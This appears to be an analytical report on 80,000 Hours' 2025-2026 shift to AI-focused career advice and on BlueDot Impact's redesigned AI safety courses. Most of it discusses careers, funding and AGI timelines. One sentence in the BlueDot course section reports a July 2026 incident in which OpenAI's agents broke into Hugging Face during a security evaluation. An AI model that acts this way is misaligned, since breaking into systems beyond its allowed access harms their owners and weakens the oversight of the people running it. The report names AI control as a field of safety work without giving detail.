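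By May 2026, 80,000 Hours had softened the AGI date from its 2025 announcement, but its focus stayed just as narrow. When it restated its strategy that month, it chose to focus on power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power, and biological risks made worse by AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). The forecast may have prompted the shift, but the organisation's case for it does not seem to depend on AGI arriving by 2030.

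### The case for staying broad

Complaints that 80,000 Hours had narrowed its advice to AI date back to at least 2019. That year, a writer using the name EarlyVelcro argued in *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?* that its main advice page placed AI above every other cause. Staff replied that only two of its nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety. One staff member, Howie Lempel, expected AI to make up a smaller part of its content over the next few years. In 2025, staff no longer disputed that the advice had narrowed to AI, and they defended the change.

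The most careful objection in the comments on the announcement came from zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time and largely accepted that the long-term future should guide what people do now. He still thought the best cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to commit to one. Ranking existential risk above global health or animal welfare may require giving enormous weight to small chances of affecting vast numbers of future people, and he wanted some effort to go to causes that don't depend on that reasoning. He also doubted that shorter timelines had strengthened the case for AI as an existential risk, since AGI could arrive sooner and still develop more gradually afterwards.

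Koehler replied that she thought the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without such extreme reasoning, though doing so might require some concern for future people. She added that 80,000 Hours had long given existential risk more weight than the wider movement did, while others continued to support other causes. She thought the movement could remain diverse without every organisation being diverse. Zdgroff found this reasonable but still disagreed. He thought the argument's weak point was serious enough that an organisation that had started out general should not give AGI such overwhelming priority.

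Another commenter argued that whoever runs a natural monopoly, such as the Forum or a university's effective altruism group, has a duty to serve people with different priorities. Career advice is not a natural monopoly, the commenter said, because a competitor can offer it to anyone who wants it. This is a good answer to the claim that 80,000 Hours owed the movement a general service. Whether anyone would lose by the change then depends on how good the competitors are and how soon they can grow.

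A later critic wrote that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the comparison of causes finished. In the reply, Koehler acknowledged that it is hard to stay open to changing one's mind about how to improve the world while pursuing a chosen approach with enough focus to succeed. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours calls itself "cause-neutral" and says it would change its work if AI stopped being the most pressing problem. But an organisation that does almost no research on other causes is less likely to notice that one of them has become more important, unless outsiders do that research.

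### A second brand for AI

Many critics accepted the new AI work but objected to what it displaced. A commenter named Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to start its AI programme under another name and keep at least a small general service under the old one. Rocky argued that newer projects could not quickly replace the refined advice, public trust and high search rankings that 80,000 Hours had built up over thirteen years.

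Another reader reduced the argument to two premises, that effective altruism should have one organisation that gives advice across causes and that 80,000 Hours is the best candidate. Someone replied that the same reasoning works for AI, because the movement urgently needs a strong AI careers service and only 80,000 Hours could provide one quickly. If both are right, the decision depends on which gap others could fill sooner, and nobody in the exchange had figures for that.

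Staff had considered a second website. Koehler leaned weakly towards changing the existing one, partly because building a new audience would take time and the shift felt urgent. That reason depends on AGI arriving soon. If it were twenty years away, keeping the general service would be worth the few years needed to establish a second name.

Cody Fenwick, who also worked at 80,000 Hours, gave two further reasons. The decision was about how to use the existing staff and website, and a new name would not add to them. He also thought the site failed to convey how urgent its writers believed AI to be, and he wanted it to be honest about that whether or not there was a second site. Honesty is a good reason to feature AI prominently on the front page, but it does not require anyone to stop researching other careers. 80,000 Hours justified stopping that research by its limited capacity, an argument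 that depends on its judgement that an hour spent on AI does more good than an hour spent on anything else.

Romain, who had translated the career guide into French, had a different concern about the name. He had found effective altruism while searching for ways to do good with his career, and thought he would have skipped a site labelled as being about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and AI had received the largest part of his donations in the previous year. Staff told him that they planned to keep the general branding but make the focus on AGI much clearer, and would test different wordings on users. Another commenter preferred an openly AI-focused name, since people might otherwise assume that 80,000 Hours still covered careers in global health and not step in to do so themselves.

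The organisation did create something close to a second brand in video. By September 2025, its YouTube channel AI in Context had over 150,000 subscribers, more than three times as many as the main 80,000 Hours channel. This weakens the claim that a new name would take years to find an audience, at least on YouTube, though a careers website that relies on search rankings and recommendations could well have grown more slowly.

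### Nuclear and biosecurity specialists

Rocky also argued that if transformative AI were only five years away, people who had spent their careers reducing nuclear risks or preparing for pandemics would need to do their most effective work immediately, whatever they thought of AGI forecasts. An adviser that treated those fields as secondary might therefore leave the world less prepared for AI.

80,000 Hours mostly agreed. Fenwick replied that the new strategy included such work if it was important in a world of rapidly advancing AI. He cited a recent update on mirror biology, the possible creation of organisms from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. He also thought specialists could plan better if they knew how a short timeline might affect their field. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, confirmed that he counted biosecurity and nuclear security as relevant.

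The remaining disagreement is about work with no particular link to AI. A biosecurity researcher worried about AI-designed viruses could still expect advice from 80,000 Hours, but someone choosing between two careers in arms control might not find any new research to help. 80,000 Hours suggested that somebody else set up a careers service for people whose work isn't tied to AI. Its 2026 strategy makes the same distinction, including biological risks that AI makes worse.

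Rocky added that people and animals would still be suffering in the years before any catastrophe, and that reducing this suffering would still matter. Fenwick fully agreed, and said only that 80,000 Hours thought its own next efforts would do more good if they went towards AI. Asked separately about animals, Binksmith, the chief of staff, said the organisation still counted the welfare of non-human beings when it judged impact.

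### Newcomers who arrive through other causes

Much of the worry was about people who had never heard of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 59% of respondents named the organisation as important in getting them involved, more than any other factor. Zdgroff pointed to another survey result, that about 30% of people in the movement would not have joined if it had not focused on their top cause.

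*The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* (BiologyTranslated, 2025) describes one such route. The writer found the site's list of world problems, used its career coaching, and moved from planning a career in clinical medicine to biosecurity. The writer estimated a more than 50% chance that they would never have joined effective altruism if the site had offered only AI.

University groups that referred students to 80,000 Hours had a practical problem. Noah, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said his group ended its introductory course by asking participants to apply for the organisation's advice. The organisers had already felt uneasy about this the previous term, because they presented the service as open to every cause while knowing it leaned towards AI. They now expected to send people elsewhere. Binksmith suggested giving students a list of several advisers, encouraging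 them to attend networking events, and explaining what 80,000 Hours might overlook. Other readers thought the new clarity was an improvement, because students could see in advance where the advice was likely to lead.

Bowerman answered that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Nick Laing, a commenter who defended work on global health, replied that the organisation brought in a great many people whatever its purpose was. Messinger more frankly called the likely loss "definitely a hit", but thought it worth taking. Koehler hoped that urgency would attract others, including older people whom the earlier message had not reached. AI also seemed less abstract to the public than it once had.

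Older professionals can often contribute sooner, so gaining them would help if timelines are short. The surveys cannot show whether the exchange was a good one, because they count people who joined under the old approach and omit anyone a message about AI might have attracted. The video figures do include people reached by the new approach, but 80,000 Hours has not shown how many viewers went on to work on any of these problems.

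### The tone and timing of the announcement

The post acknowledged that the shift was a bet and that other causes would become more neglected. Laing thought this acknowledgement was far from enough. The post did not mention that people working in global health or animal welfare might feel abandoned by an organisation they had long recommended, or that fewer people might discover effective altruism. He suspected that staff had discussed these drawbacks, and thought that leaving them out made a considered decision look careless.

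Bowerman, who had come to effective altruism through global health, apologised and wrote that he wished he had done more to reduce the hurt. Koehler, who had reviewed the draft, said she had focused on making it clear and short, and wished she had also helped show how staff had weighed the costs. Barnes sympathised with those who felt left behind and quoted a friend who hated "that this is the timeline we're in". Laing welcomed the replies, though they came in the comments, where fewer people would see them.

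BiologyTranslated objected to the lack of warning because a few months' notice would have let other advisers prepare and let course organisers check which links they depended on. One reader doubted that notice would have done much more than soften the shock. Another said the announcement only made official what had long been true of the movement's leading organisations, and preferred having it stated openly. This partly persuaded BiologyTranslated. The case for notice is still strong if other organisations were supposed to take over the work, since they need time to hire advisers. After people asked 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism how services would change, Bowerman posted a tentative plan for each programme.

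### Who took over the general advice

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider community, did not follow 80,000 Hours. Its chief of staff supported changing plans in response to new evidence and agreed that reducing AI risk was critically important, but said the Centre would continue to promote the movement's principles without concentrating on one cause. The chief of staff also expected that the Centre would have to help fill some of the gaps left by 80,000 Hours' change.

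For individual advice, staff at 80,000 Hours recommended two smaller organisations, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, which covers a wider range of causes. Barnes saw the three organisations' job boards as complementary, with 80,000 Hours covering existential risk, Probably Good leaning towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covering animals. He thought a new board for all causes might therefore be unnecessary. One AI safety worker who had been reluctant to recommend Probably Good looked at its site again and found it much improved.

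A student who wanted advice on careers outside AI could therefore get it elsewhere in March 2025. Some university groups were also advising students themselves. One had made career conversations with its mentors compulsory the term before, using a worksheet adapted from 80,000 Hours. But these reports date from the first days after the announcement, when critics were already describing the alternatives as tiny compared with 80,000 Hours. The 80,000 Hours site had received 6.6 million visits in 2024, and its advisers had held over 1,300 calls. Nobody in the discussion said how many people Probably Good could advise, and it remains unclear how much of that demand it or anyone else has since met.

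## 80,000 Hours' advice to individuals

By 2026, 80,000 Hours put much more weight on speed when advising people who wanted to work on AI risk. Matt Beard, one of its advisers, set out the quickest route in a guide that Qureshi (2026) lists as *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*. In an interview with Qureshi for the organisation's podcast on 7 May 2026, Todd said the guide had just been released.

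### A job search in three months

Beard spoke to hundreds of people who wanted to reduce AI risks and gave the same advice on almost every call. He thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months.

A candidate starts by building context, the advisers' word for familiarity with AI safety's main problems, arguments and organisations. Beard recommends a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening at half an hour a day, so this step alone would take about seven weeks. By the end, the candidate should be able to talk to someone at an AI safety conference for 30 minutes and leave them thinking she understands the core problems and a few possible solutions.

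Candidates also need a view, however loosely held, on how fast AI will progress over the next few years, which problems are most pressing as a result, and which organisations have a convincing plan. So a forecast is both a reason to hurry and something a hiring manager may ask about. Beard warns that different employers may hope for different answers, citing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest groups, and the think tank CSET as examples.

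The next task is to work out which skills to offer. Beard tells people to read job advertisements before they are ready to apply, and then to try small projects that take a weekend or a few evenings. A candidate might write about a think tank's report, build a data dashboard or host an event. If the project bores her or makes her miserable, she finds out before committing much time.

He wants people to apply for jobs and fellowships even if they are unsure how competitive they are, because many underrate themselves and the work tests teach them something. He suggests dividing applications roughly as follows:

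- 25% go to dream jobs, where the candidate aims high and expects to learn from the process.
- 50% go to the kind of job she is mainly looking for.
- The rest, depending on her situation, go to safer jobs outside AI safety that would build a particular skill for a year.

So even the three-month plan includes some applications for a slower route. There are also fewer fellowships for generalists than for researchers, so Beard recommends that people who are good at running projects go straight to full-time operations jobs.

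He puts great weight on meeting people, because he thinks that half an hour over coffee with someone in the field can teach more than a month of studying alone, and that a trusted referral saves an employer a lot of time. He suggests visiting San Francisco, London or Washington, or moving to one of them if possible, though this costs far more than anything else the guide recommends. But he adds that employers hire many people from cold applications, often through paid work tests that they mark anonymously.

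80,000 Hours advises people who still have no offers to practise with specific goals and regular feedback, build a portfolio of projects, and publish what they make. It hired one of its own staff, Luca, this way. He had built a careers platform called the AI Safety Talent Network, someone recommended him, and he got the job after a multi-stage assessment. Publishing needs more care in policy. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Beard advised aspiring political staffers and think tank employees to think about how they present themselves online. He wrote that having a few people who can vouch for them may matter more early in their careers.

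Beard doesn't expect the plan to work for everyone. Side projects may not make up for a lack of relevant experience, and some people will first need an intermediate job for about a year, perhaps in software engineering, a congressional office or communications.

There is little evidence that three months is enough. Beard reports that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps, but he doesn't say how many people followed them and didn't find work. The timetable is also tight. Someone who reads for half an hour a day would have five or six weeks left for everything else, including employers' hiring rounds, so they would have to do several steps at once or quit their job.

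*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* recounts that its author expected in summer 2023 to need a few years to build skills and connections, but found a job in AI policy three months after leaving a software job. The author warned that the story might not generalise, but it shows that quick moves were possible around the time of Hilton's career review, which recommended a much more patient approach.

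Todd gave Qureshi similar advice but said more about what to do if it fails. He suggested that job seekers ask people at the organisations they might join what to do over the next three months to have the best chance of being hired. He said those who apply widely and get no offers should spend a year or two learning a useful skill, which they could do in a startup, in government or in a different cause. They could also help without changing jobs, by donating, explaining the risks to others, or building political support for a pause in AI development. As an example of where donations could help, Todd named METR, which measures how close AI is to automating AI research. Its staff had told him they had about 30 excellent projects but the capacity for only one or two in the next quarter.

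### What employers asked for

Beard's advice to publish came partly from a survey that Todd ran in 2025 with Conor Barnes of the job board. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers responses from 38 people who run leading organisations working to make AGI go well. Respondents most often mentioned BlueDot's courses as preparation for newcomers, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which suits people interested in European AI policy, and then MATS.

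Several respondents said that, outside technical AI research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give candidates enough context to get hired if they were talented or had one to three years' experience in a relevant skill. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience was plenty. These respondents found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field.

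These answers support a quick move by someone who already has a useful skill and lacks only context. Most people without such a skill would also need the one to three years. Barnes also did not say how many employers "several" meant. BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* and got a more demanding answer. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently and had a strong track record, though a few impressive projects could substitute for years of professional experience.

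None of the hard-to-find profiles in the 2025 survey is a technical researcher. Todd told Qureshi that more technical researchers would still be great, but that people too easily equate AI risk with alignment and assume nobody else can help. Organisations also needed people for communications, policy and operations, which includes management, recruitment and accounting. He thought people with no background in AI could get into such roles in a couple of months.

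The career change Todd gave as an example was much slower. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved into AI ethics and policy, and eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He used her story to show that people can become interested in a subject by getting good at it.

80,000 Hours now also recruits people well into their careers. Its *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* reports that two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, found senior management and operations jobs the hardest to fill. Employers often reject experienced applicants early because they haven't shown that they understand the organisation's priorities. These applicants also have less time than students for courses and conferences. Many employers therefore train and promote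 their own junior staff. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if they could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy, for instance by drawing up a budget that allows for AGI arriving soon.

### Demand, money and forecasts

80,000 Hours attributes the growth behind these vacancies to the urgency of the problems and a large increase in philanthropic funding. Some donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years. One nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, and would need more managers to do so regardless of when AGI arrives.

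The field was also short of senior technical researchers to mentor the many young ones that training programmes were already producing, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring. In 2023, Hilton had blamed the scarcity of jobs on a shortage of managers. These reasons would justify widening the advice beyond research even if forecasts had not changed.

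Short timelines explain the urgency of this advice better than funding does. Advisers sometimes invite experienced professionals to take an "impact sabbatical", a few years at a lower salary before they return to the private sector. 80,000 Hours justifies this by saying that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. If AGI were thirty years away, there would be no special reason to take the sabbatical now. Funding and forecasts are hard to separate completely, though, because donors who expect AGI soon have a reason to spend faster.

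A count of vacancies gives a better idea of demand than employers' impressions do. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* used the skill labels on 80,000 Hours' job board to sort AI safety and security jobs advertised there between March 2023 and March 2026. A job could have more than one label.

| Skill | Share of all 3,654 postings |
|---|---|
| Research | 43% |
| Policy | 24% |
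| Software engineering | 21% |
| Operations | 19%, or perhaps 15% after allowing for a change of labels |
| Information security | 19% |
| Management | 14% |
| Outreach | 7% |

Research was still by far the most common requirement, but 52% of the 349 leadership jobs required management skills and only 9% required research skills. Nearly half of the 645 vacancies at six AI companies required information security skills, which career advisers and training programmes do not usually emphasise.

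The analysis pools all three years, so it can't show whether demand changed as forecasts shortened. Those forecasts also influence which jobs the job board lists. Barnes has explained that the board selects jobs for people who expect transformative AI in the coming years, including jobs that mainly build career capital.

### Todd's three scenarios

Todd's interview with Qureshi is more useful than the guide for deciding who should hurry. He thinks the main thing to forecast is when AI will be able to do AI research itself. Each company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, about a thousand times the present workforce. He cites Forethought's estimate that five years of progress could plausibly then happen in one. By the end of that year, AI might be able to do almost any remote job.

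He divides the future into three scenarios. The names in the table are shorthand.

| Scenario | What happens | Dates | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Staff at the leading AI companies are right, and AI can do their research within a couple of years | AGI in perhaps 2028 to 2030 | Whatever helps soonest |
| Medium | The same process, delayed by bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power | Automated AI researcher in the early 2030s | Some time spent on career capital |
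| Plateau | Current methods run out and adding computing power becomes too expensive | Potentially several decades without AGI | Much more career capital, and exploring many options |

Todd didn't say how likely he thought each one was. He reported that some of the forecasters with the best records saw a 10% chance of automated AI research during 2026, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Both figures are for automated AI research, which Todd expects to come before AGI.

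Todd accepts that work in the short scenario has more leverage and that this is a reason for urgency, but he notes that a student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government post could help perhaps 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. The graduate may therefore do better to prepare for the medium scenario, at the risk of being too late. The official has less career capital left to gain, so she can concentrate on the short scenario.

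Todd pictures a person's ability to help rising over time while the leverage of each unit of work falls, and he puts the best year to aim for where the two curves cross. Strictly, the best year is when the ability gained from one more year of preparation would just offset the leverage lost by waiting. Ability that grows tenfold over ten years grows about 26% a year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as leverage falls by less than about 21% a year. For hundredfold growth, the limit is about 37%. The loss from waiting has to include the chance that AGI arrives first, which alone would be 16% a year if the median forecast were four years away and the chance were the same every year.

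Todd compares the graduate with an official who succeeded, but most graduates who enter government will not reach such a post. If one in ten did and the others remained as useful as they were at the start, the average gain would be about elevenfold instead of his hundredfold, and less than twofold instead of his tenfold. A graduate with a poor chance of promotion therefore has much less reason to wait than his example suggests.

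Todd advises most people to aim for a date slightly later than the short scenario. Beard seems to agree, despite having written the guide to a three-month job search. In another comment, he wrote that forecasts should not rule out building skills over a longer period, and that if AGI came tomorrow he probably couldn't help directly anyway. He has also told a student that a first job after college may be more about learning than immediate impact.

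A shorter forecast changed a decision in Todd's own career. In about 2016, after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, 80,000 Hours issued what he calls a mini call to action on AI. He almost wishes he had followed it, because many who did now hold senior posts in the field. He stayed with effective altruism, partly because people who joined the movement could switch to whichever problem proved most pressing. As his timelines shortened, he came to think that direct work on AI was the better choice. Those now in senior posts entered early and had about ten years to rise, so their success is a better argument for choosing AI than for expecting quick results.

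### The book

Todd's book *80,000 Hours* came out on 26 May 2026. *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast from the same day, introduced the book as fully rewritten for AI, ten years after the first edition. Todd puts AI risks first, but he told Qureshi that his views on causes take up a relatively small part of the book and that most of it offers general ways of choosing a career.

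80,000 Hours' basic plan is an old one. On EconTalk (2026), Todd described a career as a series of next steps in which people explore promising paths, build valuable skills, and then apply them to important problems. This order suits the medium and plateau scenarios, but someone who expects AGI in 2029 would have to rush the first two stages or combine them with work on those problems.

Todd has also changed his advice on which skills to build, based on both what AI can do and when AGI might arrive. He looks for skills that AI will struggle to automate fully, that become more useful alongside AI, that produce something people would buy much more of, and that take others a long time to learn. One example is electrical work on data centres in Virginia. He thinks AI research and engineering may also keep gaining value until shortly before full automation, because the parts that people still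 do become the bottleneck. If he is right, technical training can be worthwhile even if AGI arrives fairly soon, provided people finish it in time.

### The technical research page and the PhD

Much of 80,000 Hours' older advice is still online alongside the new. In August 2026, its page on technical AI safety research was largely the same as its 2023 career review. Readers can compare the page with two copies of the 2023 text, *AI safety technical research career review* and 80,000 Hours' *New career review AI safety technical research*.

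| Subject | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future research leads | On track if they could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD | Same |
| Strong software engineers | Can apply for research contributor jobs immediately | Same |
| Time needed to prepare | Sometimes under a year, possibly several years | Same |
| Transformative AI | Plausible by the end of the 2030s | Same |
| People doing technical safety work | About 300, given as a current figure | About 300, given as an estimate from 2022 |
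| Example of work on safety standards | ARC Evals | METR, the new name of ARC Evals |
| Leading AI developers | Usually called "labs" | Usually called "companies" |

Most of the differences are updated names and dates. 80,000 Hours now lists its largest funder as Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's name since late 2025, so someone edited the page well after the announcement on AGI. That edit may have been part of a site-wide change, so it doesn't show that anyone reconsidered the passage on timelines and decided to keep it.

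The page and the three-month guide partly cover different jobs. Beard says research-heavy roles need more specialised knowledge, and the employers who were satisfied with a short course made an exception for technical research. 80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of research leads have PhDs, and that a place on a top-20 machine learning programme will probably require something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Nobody starting from scratch could do that in three months. People can also start as contributors and become leads, and the distinction between the two roles is becoming less clear at some large companies.

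Advice to spend a long time preparing also appears in newer material. In April 2025, five weeks after announcing its focus on AGI, 80,000 Hours released *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a compilation of career advice from past podcast guests. In one of the older interviews, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, recommends that people early in their careers become very good at something that will still be useful if they change cause, such as managing projects or communicating ideas. He argues that it is hard to predict which job or problem a person will end up working on. That argument still applies if AGI may be close, but the advice depends on having time to use the skill afterwards.

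The old and new advice conflict most over whether to do a PhD. A student who started one in autumn 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2032. If she first worked as a research assistant for a year or two, she might not finish until 2034. She would probably be too late in Todd's short scenario, would graduate at about the time AI became able to do research in his medium one, and would have decades of work ahead of her if AI progress plateaued. The page still includes Hilton's point that students can leave early, but a reader who relied on the page alone would plan around the end of the 2030s and wouldn't learn that the organisation's co-founder takes seriously the possibility of AGI before she graduates.

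## BlueDot Impact's redesigned courses

In 2023, the BlueDot courses that employers often mentioned as preparation took up to three months of part-time study. By 2026, a newcomer could finish BlueDot's main introductory course in five days.

### From twelve weeks to five days

BlueDot Impact's first alignment course of 2023 ran from February to April, with eight weeks of reading and online discussion followed by a four-week project. (Alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.) BlueDot expected participants to spend about four hours a week on this course and about five on its *AI Governance Course*, which had the same structure.

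| Course | Length | Total hours | Meant for | What participants did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment, early 2023 | 12 weeks | About 48 | People who wanted to help reduce risks from future AI | Finished a project and considered how to contribute |
| Intro to Transformative AI, December 2024 | 5 days | 15 | People who wanted to understand the subject quickly | Looked for a first step, using new contacts |
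| AGI Strategy, 2026 | 5 days or 5 weeks | 25 | Professionals changing direction, future specialists and serious newcomers | Wrote an action plan, then took a further course, joined a programme or applied for a grant |
| Technical AI Safety, 2026 | 6 days or 6 weeks | 30 | Mainly machine learning engineers | Could start a 25-hour project and get help with placement |

The five-day introduction ran from 2 to 6 December 2024, at three hours a day. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* promised participants "the context and connections" to begin contributing. Participants covered the technical basics of AI and debated possible futures in small groups, and one round had 20 places, according to BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI*. BlueDot also condensed its existing material into five-day versions, including the *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, which took about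 15 hours.

The total workload has changed less than the schedule. An engineer who takes Technical AI Safety and then the project, which BlueDot now offers separately, spends 55 hours on them, slightly more than the whole 2023 alignment course took. The main difference is that she can finish the reading and discussion in six days, and can stop before the project if the work doesn't suit her.

Finishing eleven weeks sooner saves about 4% of a five-year timeline, so a short forecast alone is only a modest reason for the faster format. Keeping participants to the end may be a stronger one. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, down from 71% in the March round, and suspected that an added week caused the drop. The drop is small and could have other causes, but a third of participants were absent by that session.

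### The 2025 redesign

BlueDot Impact traced its redesign to December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The model's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even some experts. BlueDot concluded that AI progress would not slow down and that its courses "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

Staff then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety. They asked how soon AI might pose major risks, how much it would cost to control, how quickly dangerous abilities would spread, whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The answers led to opposite strategies. Experts who worried most about malicious users tended to favour central government control of AI training, while those who feared concentrated power preferred to make society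 more resilient and let many groups train AI.

BlueDot borrowed the engineering principle of defence in depth, in which several independent safeguards protect against the same danger. A nuclear reactor, for instance, has a containment vessel and backup cooling. BlueDot sorted most AI safety work into five layers and planned courses for people who might work in each.

| Layer | Aim | Example of a job |
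|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop hostile or reckless groups from training unacceptably dangerous AI | Treaty negotiator |
| Detect | Find out what an AI system can do before it causes harm | Capability evaluator |
| Constrain | Keep an AI system under control even if it has dangerous abilities | Control engineer |
| Withstand | Help society survive attacks that use AI | Cybersecurity specialist |
| Adapt | Manage the social upheaval and share the benefits widely | Economist |

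Faster progress led BlueDot to broaden its courses, whereas Hobbhahn, planning for 2027, had cut his list to what a lab could do immediately. BlueDot's five layers spread people across kinds of safeguard, while Ord recommends spreading them across possible AGI dates. Negotiating a treaty or reforming economic policy can take many years, so BlueDot could train people for all five layers and still have nearly all of them working on plans that take effect too late. The scheme also depends on the layers failing independently, because adding more would help much less if one advance in AI defeated several of them together.

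BlueDot Impact's new range had three levels. The first was *The Future of AI Course*, a two-hour introduction for the general public, with a lesson on why very powerful AI could arrive this decade. The second had four longer courses, on AGI strategy, governance, technical safety and "defensive engineering", meaning building resilient infrastructure. For the third, BlueDot planned advanced programmes, which the specialists it was hiring would design. It expected the work to start in late 2025 and take a year. It now describes its courses as covering AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and does not mention defensive engineering.

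### The AGI Strategy course

BlueDot expects newcomers to start with AGI Strategy, a free course in which participants do three hours of reading and writing for each two-hour video meeting with about eight others and an expert. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is written for applicants who already follow the subject and doubt that the people building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well. BlueDot wants experts from fields such as policy, security and operations, people heading for technical or governance jobs who need the wider picture, and newcomers ready to make a large change. It tells applicants that it doesn't care about their CVs and that recent groups have included teachers and lawyers.

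Local groups run the course too. BlueDot estimated at the end of 2023 that more than 100 groups were using its curricula. AI Safety Montréal scheduled its own version for five Monday evenings starting 23 November 2026, and its page, *AGI Strategy course*, lists many of the core readings.

Participants first study the race between companies to build AGI and why competitors find it hard to coordinate. BlueDot has added a case study on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

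The second unit covers timelines. Participants read Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030*, the *AI 2027* scenario and David Owen's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, along with trend data from Epoch and a risk report from METR. They also study how progress might accelerate once AI helps to build AI. In an earlier version of the syllabus, shown in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, this topic took up almost two and a half hours, compared with half an hour for the technical trends behind AI progress so far.

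The third unit covers loss of control, concentrated power and biological misuse. None of these risks depends on AGI arriving by 2030, so someone who rejected the early dates could still find the rest of the course persuasive. The dates add urgency, and the course presents them before participants decide what to do.

BlueDot Impact's 2023 course also covered forecasts. The *Unit 1* readings included *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, Scott Alexander's essay about Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which compared the computing needs of AI with those of the human brain and had a median of about 2050. In 2025, participants read a case for a date twenty years earlier than Cotra's median.

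The fourth unit of *AGI Strategy*, BlueDot Impact's main introductory course, has changed most since the redesign. It used to be called "Defence in Depth" and covered three of the five layers (prevent, constrain and withstand). The revised outline replaces it with "Strategies for the AGI Transition". Participants compare proposals, including *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which shares four authors with *AI 2027*, and read objections by Tom Davidson and Richard Ngo. They finish the unit by writing their own assessment. The five layers no longer have their own unit in the course, although the Montréal reading list includes a paper on defence in depth against biological threats.

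In the last unit, participants choose a problem, study it further and write a personal action plan. They can also write an optional one-page summary of what they intend to do. The times in an earlier outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* add up to two and three-quarter hours, excluding the summary. Participants can choose a next step in that time, but they have hardly enough time to test whether it is a good one.

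### Projects, grants and help for founders

At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact had not tracked attendance. Its first project sprint, in February, was unstructured, and BlueDot later called it unhelpful. By October, people on the pandemics course were working together on projects that staff thought were good.

A year later, anyone who wanted a certificate from BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Course* had to submit a project. Half the participants in the June 2024 round completed one, up from 36% in March, and the share of projects rated high-quality rose from 42% to 56%. If no one submitted more than one project, the proportion of participants who produced a high-quality one nearly doubled, from about 15% to 28%. BlueDot staff presumably rated the projects, and the figures do not measure what employers thought of them.

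The project is now its own course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*. Participants meet an expert every week and publish their work so that employers and funders can see it. BlueDot also offers small, quick grants to help pay for these projects. A post in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) announced that BlueDot had given out $50,000 in rapid grants and wanted to triple that amount. Larger grants pay for people to change careers or start organisations.

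BlueDot has also brought some people together in person. Its September 2026 post "Can you teach context?" describes Context Week, a four-day experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute. According to Beard's guide, building context takes weeks.

BlueDot Impact began helping founders when it launched its AGI Strategy course with a $1 million fund. Within two months, the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier or current ventures. BlueDot invited a handful of them to "incubator weeks" and spent $130,000 on two efforts, one to build a risk model for AI insurance and the other to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

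These founders brought their own ideas, but BlueDot also wanted to find out whether it could recruit people for a problem it had already chosen. It spent three weeks studying stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics. Staff interviewed more than 50 experts and learned of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time. The worry was that in a severe pandemic, perhaps one caused by someone using AI to design a weapon, workers without good respirators would stop delivering food, water and power, and a lockdown would collapse. BlueDot estimated that stockpiles for North America could cost between $1 billion and $20 billion. It considered past success the best predictor of future success, so it looked for entrepreneurs who had already built companies rather than recent graduates with a BlueDot certificate.

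According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation has trained more than 10,000 people, raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants. It has 20 staff and plans to reach 50 within a year. The training figure counts people who took a course, whatever they did afterwards. BlueDot now reports 400 participants in its first course in 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023, well short of the 2,000 graduates it had claimed for those years.

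### Starting from a problem

BlueDot used to advertise speed more directly. Its home page once carried the line "Build a career in AI safety, fast" beside a claim that a quarter of graduates found impactful roles within six months. MATS's profile *Dewi Erwan* describes BlueDot's chief executive as helping talented people have an impact "as fast as possible".

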